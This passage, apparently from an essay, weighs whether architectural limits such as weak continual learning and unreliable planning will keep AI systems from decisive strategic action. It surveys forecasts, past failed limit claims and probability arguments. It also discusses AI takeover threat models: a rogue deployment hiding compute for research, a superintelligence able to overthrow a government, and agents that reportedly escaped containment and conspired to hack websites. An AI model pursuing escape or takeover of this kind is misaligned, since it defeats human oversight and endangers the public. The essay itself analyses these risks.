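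The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports a better result from Anthropic's real research sessions. Judges preferred the AI's proposed next step to the human researcher's in 50% of cases for Opus 4.7 and 60% for Mythos. Choosing a good next step within an existing project is easier than deciding which project to begin, so the two results do not conflict. An attempt to replace the transformer might require months of work on designs that perform worse than existing ones before anyone learned whether they were worth pursuing.

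### When engineering is enough

Some missing abilities might not require a new architecture. The September panel expected the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, and regarded continual learning as truly solved only at that point. According to O'Neill, the programming company Cursor already tests an updated version of its model Composer every five hours and deploys it only if it has improved. An agent updated this often could make a mistake in the morning and have learned from it by the evening, although its weights stay fixed while it works.

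Forgetting is still an obstacle. O'Neill said that after several hundred small updates based on one company's work, a model starts to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so the model forgets less but also gains little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, added that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers still train new ones from scratch.

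Even so, AI is well suited to researching this problem because success is fairly easy to measure. Researchers can train a network on a long series of tasks and check whether it still does well on the early ones. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, where a proof shows whether a new idea works. A good benchmark for lasting learning would also show this, though more slowly and less certainly.

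Judgment about people who resist is harder for AI research to improve. No quick test shows whether a new design would make a system better at deciding when to trust a general, so thousands of automated researchers would have no reliable measure to optimise. The argument that AI research will remove today's limits is therefore stronger for lasting learning than for strategic judgment.

### Erdil's slower path

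In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed two people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a "software-only singularity" is near. In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems use both far more efficiently to produce still better systems. The gains continue through many factors of ten, and a company might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is weak and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects more modest advances, such as AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

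Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal speed, while METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice the normal speed. Reaching the higher speed depends on whether improvements in AI speed up research faster than the remaining ideas get harder. Suppose software takes six months to double in efficiency. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 27 months if each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, but nearly 17 years if each takes 25% more. One year of data from one company, with estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

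Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects limitations such as inefficient learning from data to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates, leaving systems that learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. One can accept this argument and still grant that current systems lack important abilities. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, also grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

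Kokotajlo's reply is weakest on how AI research would become fully automated in the first place. If AI can't take over the last part of research because it learns slowly on the job, that problem has to be solved before full automation, which was supposed to solve it. Human researchers could still find a solution with a lot of AI help, but until then progress would be closer to the 50% row of the table than the 5% row. But forecasts of slow progress have become shorter. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil defended a forecast of about 30 years for full automation of remote work, and his median for full automation is now 14 years. Even on his slower path, an architectural limit would be temporary by the standards of most public policy.

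Successful research would not by itself give an AI system a decisive advantage. The company that paid for the experiments would have the new design first, and could test a successor before giving it any authority. A rogue deployment would have trouble doing the same research, because full-scale tests of an architecture need more computing power than it could easily hide. The design might also spread, since designs are easier to steal than computing hardware.

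Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Without a slowdown, he sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there will be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, such a system would not need to practise against real governments first.

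## How far should arguments about architectural limits be trusted?

Since the 1960s, experts have claimed that particular AI designs cannot do certain things. Several of these claims rested on sound evidence but proved wrong because someone got around the limit in a way the critics had not considered. Forecasts of rapid success have often been wrong too.

### A correct theorem about a small network

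In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied the simplest neural networks mathematically. Take a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. No choice of weights lets it compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1:

- When both inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so θ is at least 0.
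- When only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ.
- Their sum is then greater than 2θ, and therefore greater than θ, so the unit outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. The correct answer is 0.

Minsky and Papert proved much more general results of this kind. For example, if a network adds up evidence from detectors that each cover only part of a picture, it cannot determine whether the picture contains an odd or even number of dots.

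A network with a second layer can compute "exclusive or". One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third subtracts the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers would help, but nobody had a good way to train them, and they suspected that extending the work to many layers would be sterile. Many readers took the book to mean that neural networks were a dead end. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method of training networks with several layers, and their networks learned "exclusive or" among other problems.

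The 1969 theorem is still true, but the expectation that no redesign would get around it rested on intuition and was wrong. Even so, the solution took 17 years to become widely known, so someone in 1970 who expected little from neural networks over the next decade would have been right.

### Dreyfus, Simon and driverless cars

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked a different kind of AI, in which programmers wrote knowledge into a machine as symbols and rules. In a 1965 paper for RAND and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people rely mostly on skills and a sense of relevance that they cannot state as rules. He also argued that a rule needs further rules to determine when it applies, and those need others.

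Dreyfus was largely right about this method. The rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s were useful in narrow fields but often failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen, and most researchers eventually turned to systems that learn from examples. He was less reliable when he assumed that a machine would need human skills to get human results. He argued that chess masters notice promising moves without counting through the alternatives. IBM's Deep Blue lacked this skill, but in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions per second.

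Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the approach that Dreyfus criticised, made the opposite mistake in 1965, when he forecast that machines would be able to do any human job within 20 years. He and Allen Newell had already predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

Promises of driverless cars went wrong in a similar way. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Cars could already drive themselves well in good conditions. But human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a car could drive thousands of miles without a mistake and still be far too dangerous to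 sell. Driverless taxis eventually began operating in some cities.

No theorem ruled out Simon's or Musk's forecasts. The work took much longer than they expected, partly because a system that usually succeeds may still need much more work before people can rely on it.

### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models cannot plan, and that they retrieve something resembling an answer instead of working one out. In 2022, his group built PlanBench, a test in which a model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) compared earlier models with OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been released a week earlier and was trained to reason before answering. The table gives results for prompts without a worked example.

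| Problems | GPT-4 | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 blocks | 35% | 63% | 98% |
| The same problems in disguised wording | 0.2% | 0.8% | 53% |
| Disguised with random strings of characters | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| 6–20 blocks, at least 20 moves | Not reported | Not reported | 24% |

The disguised problems tested whether a model had worked out how to plan. If it had, changing the names of the actions should have made little difference. Even when the researchers told GPT-4 how to translate the disguised wording back, its score rose only to 10%.

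Kambhampati's group had a strong case against the models it first tested, since nine models from four companies each failed almost all of the disguised problems. OpenAI's o1 then solved more than half of them. Valmeekam and colleagues treated o1 as a fundamentally different kind of model, but their best guess was that OpenAI had built it from a version of GPT-4o by adding reinforcement learning and a new way of using computation before answering. If so, the earlier failures were due largely to how the models were trained and used, and did not show that the network's design ruled out planning.

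The critics were right that planning remained unreliable. When the goal was impossible, o1-preview recognised this in only 27% of cases and produced a full but useless plan in 54%. A strategist with that weakness would keep pursuing hopeless projects. o1-preview also cost $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all the standard problems in about a quarter of a second each at almost no cost.

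Fast Downward's success shows how far o1-preview was from the best available method, but an agent with access to a computer could translate its problem into a form the program accepts and run it. Kambhampati's group recommends something similar, in which a language model proposes plans and a reliable checker rejects the bad ones. The group's follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found that o1 models were much better than their predecessors at proposing plans for such a system, but still made mistakes.

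### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple soon made a broader claim about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

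Every model did well on small puzzles but collapsed to almost no correct answers as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around 8 disks, which takes 255 moves to solve. As the models approached the collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

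Critics soon found a serious flaw in another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple team had counted the models' failure to solve these versions as a failure of reasoning.

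Lawsen also argued that the models understood the Tower of Hanoi but avoided writing out very long answers. When he asked for a program to solve 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. His argument is strong for 15 disks, where the full list of moves would take about 330,000 tokens at his estimate of ten tokens per move. It is weaker for 8 disks, where the list would take only 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit.

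A replication supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short. It still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. But when the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves far fewer ways to succeed.

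Later that year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a scaffold that got around the Tower of Hanoi limit. It asked a model for one move per call and chose each move by a vote among repeated calls. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A single model making one error per 1,000 moves would have had essentially no chance. Voting works here because each move has one right answer and most calls produce it, which may not be true of a diplomatic decision.

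The Apple experiments showed that the models of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out hundreds of exact steps. But their evidence about one puzzle was invalid, and the limit on another disappeared when engineers organised the work differently. The experiments therefore did not justify calling the limits "fundamental".

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is harder to dismiss as a narrow puzzle. In 2023, critics could point to models that failed at simple arithmetic. A year later, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why models trained on so much text did not make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. One natural explanation was that they could retrieve ideas but not reason with them.

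On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63% were complete solutions and another 27% covered special cases. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The average solution used about as much computation as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

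Some of the proofs made the sort of connection that Patel had missed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer had used it in unexpected places before, but was "stunned" to find it in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

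In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

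Between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians resolved 54 problems that were in the top 100 at the time, or about one every 11 months. That rate would give about half a solution in six months, so the recent pace was around 60 times as fast. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used a different list, from Wikipedia, and estimated that a notable conjecture has about a 50% chance of being resolved within 100 years, which implies only a third of a solution per 100 problems in six months. Both lists have biases, but no plausible correction would explain a gap this large.

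As the models improved, some observers suggested that they were mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight. In November 2026, Patel still thought progress had skewed toward counterexamples. But Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 78 out of 372.

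A narrower claim has survived so far. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Binder's count does not contradict this, because it covers problems that people had already posed. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, a famous problem with a million-dollar prize, without these abilities. As with Deep Blue, current systems may lack abilities that a task once seemed to require, yet not need them to do it.

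The results are much weaker evidence about action in the real world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expects the ideas to become useful eventually (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). Proving a theorem also doesn't involve an opponent who changes the problem while the mathematician is working on it.

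### Limits that lasted

Some limits have survived for decades. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Faster computers have not changed this, and better AI will not either. Human programmers also have no known method for solving the general problem. Yet software can prove that many individual programs stop, which is usually all an engineer needs.

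Catastrophic forgetting has also lasted for more than 35 years, although nobody has proved that it is permanent. Its persistence through large changes in hardware, training methods and network designs is a better reason to take the problem seriously than the failure of any single model.

### What gets remembered

We cannot use a handful of famous cases to estimate how often claims about architectural limits fail, because people do not remember all such claims equally. Suppose critics make 20 specific claims and ten turn out to be wrong. If people retell 80% of the wrong claims and 20% of the correct ones, the public record will contain eight wrong claims and two correct ones. Critics will then appear to have been wrong 80% of the time, when they were wrong half the time.

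Vague claims about architectural limits can't be scored as right or wrong, so they are missing from the track record. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the EA Forum, asserts that language models have made no progress on hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation or reliability. A reader could point to agents that now complete week-long tasks as progress on reliability. A defender of the post could answer that this is not fundamental progress. Nobody could settle the disagreement without a test specified in advance. Kambhampati's claims look worse in hindsight partly because he published a test that a later model could pass.

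A better record would collect claims before anyone knew how they would turn out. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to handle unresolved conjectures, and the same method would work here. Each time a claim fails, the method multiplies the estimated survival rate by the share of claims standing just before the failure that did not fail. If one of 20 claims fails in the first year and one of the remaining 19 fails in the second, the estimated survival rate is 19/20 × 18/19, or 90%. Claims that still hold count only for as long as anyone has observed them, so a new claim gets less credit than one that has survived for 30 years.

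Critics can also replace a failed claim with a new one. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that sceptics once said they would worry when AI agents escaped containment and conspired to hack websites, or when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and he complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people promise to reconsider at the next milestone, then choose another once it is reached.

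But changing the test is sometimes reasonable. People who thought that winning at chess required general intelligence learned from Deep Blue that it didn't. A critic who changes the test should explain what the old one failed to measure and state in advance what result would refute the new claim, because otherwise no result could count against it.

### How Patel changed his mind

Patel is a useful example of someone revising a view about limits because he published his reasons before and after he changed his mind. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that AI was not replacing office workers because models did not improve on the job. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving the next student a page of written notes. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person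 does, for any office work.

In November 2026, Patel said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics, where it had gone from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years (Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He thinks much of AI research resembles the well-defined mathematics at which models excel. In mathematics, people also want to understand the answer, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method works, so trying huge numbers of ideas could be even more valuable in AI research.

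He also cites evidence from inside the companies, including METR's assessment of Anthropic. The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures show that researchers rely on AI much more than they did, but they don't measure how much faster researchers make discoveries.

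Patel stands by his original observation and says that GPT-6 cannot be his video editor. But he has changed his mind about how long this limitation will last, because he no longer thinks AI needs to learn like a person before it can do the research that would remove it.

The weakest step in Patel's argument is from measurable research to general ability. The critic Cindy Wu objected that choosing the right thing to measure is most of the work. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. However, none of his measures includes an opponent who adapts. He also cites a study he funded, which compared data and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better architectures did. If so, ordinary work on data may overcome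 some apparent limits of the architecture.

### Putting numbers on the four claims

A claim that current architectures cannot take decisive strategic action depends on four things, and the cases above broke down at different ones. A way to weigh such an argument is to give each part a probability, assuming that the parts before it are true, and multiply. Take the claim that a lack of lasting learning will prevent decisive action for the next five years. The following figures are only illustrative:

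- There is an 80% chance that the ability is needed.
- If it is needed, there is a 90% chance that the network lacks it, however developers train it.
- If both are true, there is a 60% chance that notes, databases and other additions cannot supply it.
- If all three are true, there is a 50% chance that nobody will find a redesign that supplies it within five years.

The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 22%, even though each part is at least 50% likely.

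| Change to one figure | Chance that the argument holds |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| A theorem makes it certain that the network lacks the ability | 24% |
| A short campaign might succeed, so the chance that the ability is needed falls to 40% | 11% |
| Good notes probably suffice, so the chance that additions fall short drops to 20% | 7% |
| AI research speeds up, so the chance of no redesign falls to 10% | 4% |

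A new theorem about the network would add little, because the claims about the network were already the most secure part of the argument. A critic would strengthen the argument more by showing that good notes fail or that no short strategy could work.

Each figure has to be conditional on the earlier parts of the argument because the parts are related. The last figure is the chance that no redesign arrives in five years, given that skilled engineers have already failed to make up for the gap with notes and other additions. That failure would suggest a harder problem, so 50% is more reasonable than the 40% someone might give if asked about a redesign in isolation. Multiplying estimates made in isolation would make the argument look weaker than it is.

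This method can also be unfair to critics in other ways. Dividing any argument into enough parts makes it look improbable, since even eight parts at 90% each give only 43%. Arguments that AI will take over, such as Carlsmith's, also have several parts and should be assessed the same way. Critics may also have several independent arguments. If lasting learning, judgment and stealth each had a 22% chance of being a decisive obstacle, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one was. That chance would be lower if the same redesign could remove all three.

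### Which evidence deserves more weight

The best support for an architectural limit is a theorem whose assumptions match the system. The theorem about a single perceptron does not apply to a network with more layers, and theorems about a single pass of a transformer do not apply to a transformer that writes out its reasoning. A reader should therefore check whether the theorem allows for as many layers, written steps and tools as the real agent has. Turing's result does allow for these, but it rules out a perfect general method, which no strategist needs.

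A failure that persists across several generations of models is stronger evidence of an architectural limit than a single failure. Suppose we start with a 30% probability that a limit is real. If it is, every model will fail. If it isn't, each generation still has a 60% chance of failing for other reasons. One failure raises the probability that the limit is real to 42%, and five in a row raise it to 85%.

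That calculation assumes the five failures are independent, which they rarely are. The models that failed Kambhampati's disguised problems had all learned in broadly similar ways, and the failures ended when OpenAI changed the training. A persistent failure is much better evidence of an architectural limit when developers have tried different methods and had a strong reason to succeed, as with catastrophic forgetting.

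One model's failure is weak evidence of an architectural limit, especially if researchers have not checked that the task is possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the solvable three-pair version of River Crossing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it easily. Even a reliable result about one model may be out of date within months.

Intuition deserves the least trust, even when it comes from an expert. Minsky and Papert understood perceptrons better than almost anyone, but their intuition about adding layers was wrong, and Simon's intuition about progress was also wrong. An expert's intuition is still useful as a source of tests. Kambhampati turned his into a set of problems that other people could use, and we could learn from the results whether or not they supported his intuition.

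### If the limit probably does not hold

A low probability that a limit holds is not evidence that danger is near. If the argument about lasting learning has a 22% chance of being right, there is a 78% chance that this obstacle will not stop an AI system. The system would still need all the other abilities and enough of an advantage over its opponents. Suppose, for illustration, that without this obstacle AI has a 30% chance of gaining the necessary abilities within five years, and that a system with those abilities has a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The overall chance is then about 2.3%, and ruling out the limit would raise it only to 3%.

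Those last two figures could be badly wrong, which would change the result. Evidence for them has to come from tests against live defenders and from how much authority people give AI systems, because the history of failed limits cannot provide it. Simon's forecast was wrong by decades even though no one had proved that machines could not do human jobs.

Even a modest probability can justify preparation. Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. According to Patel, they agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a workable plan in either case.
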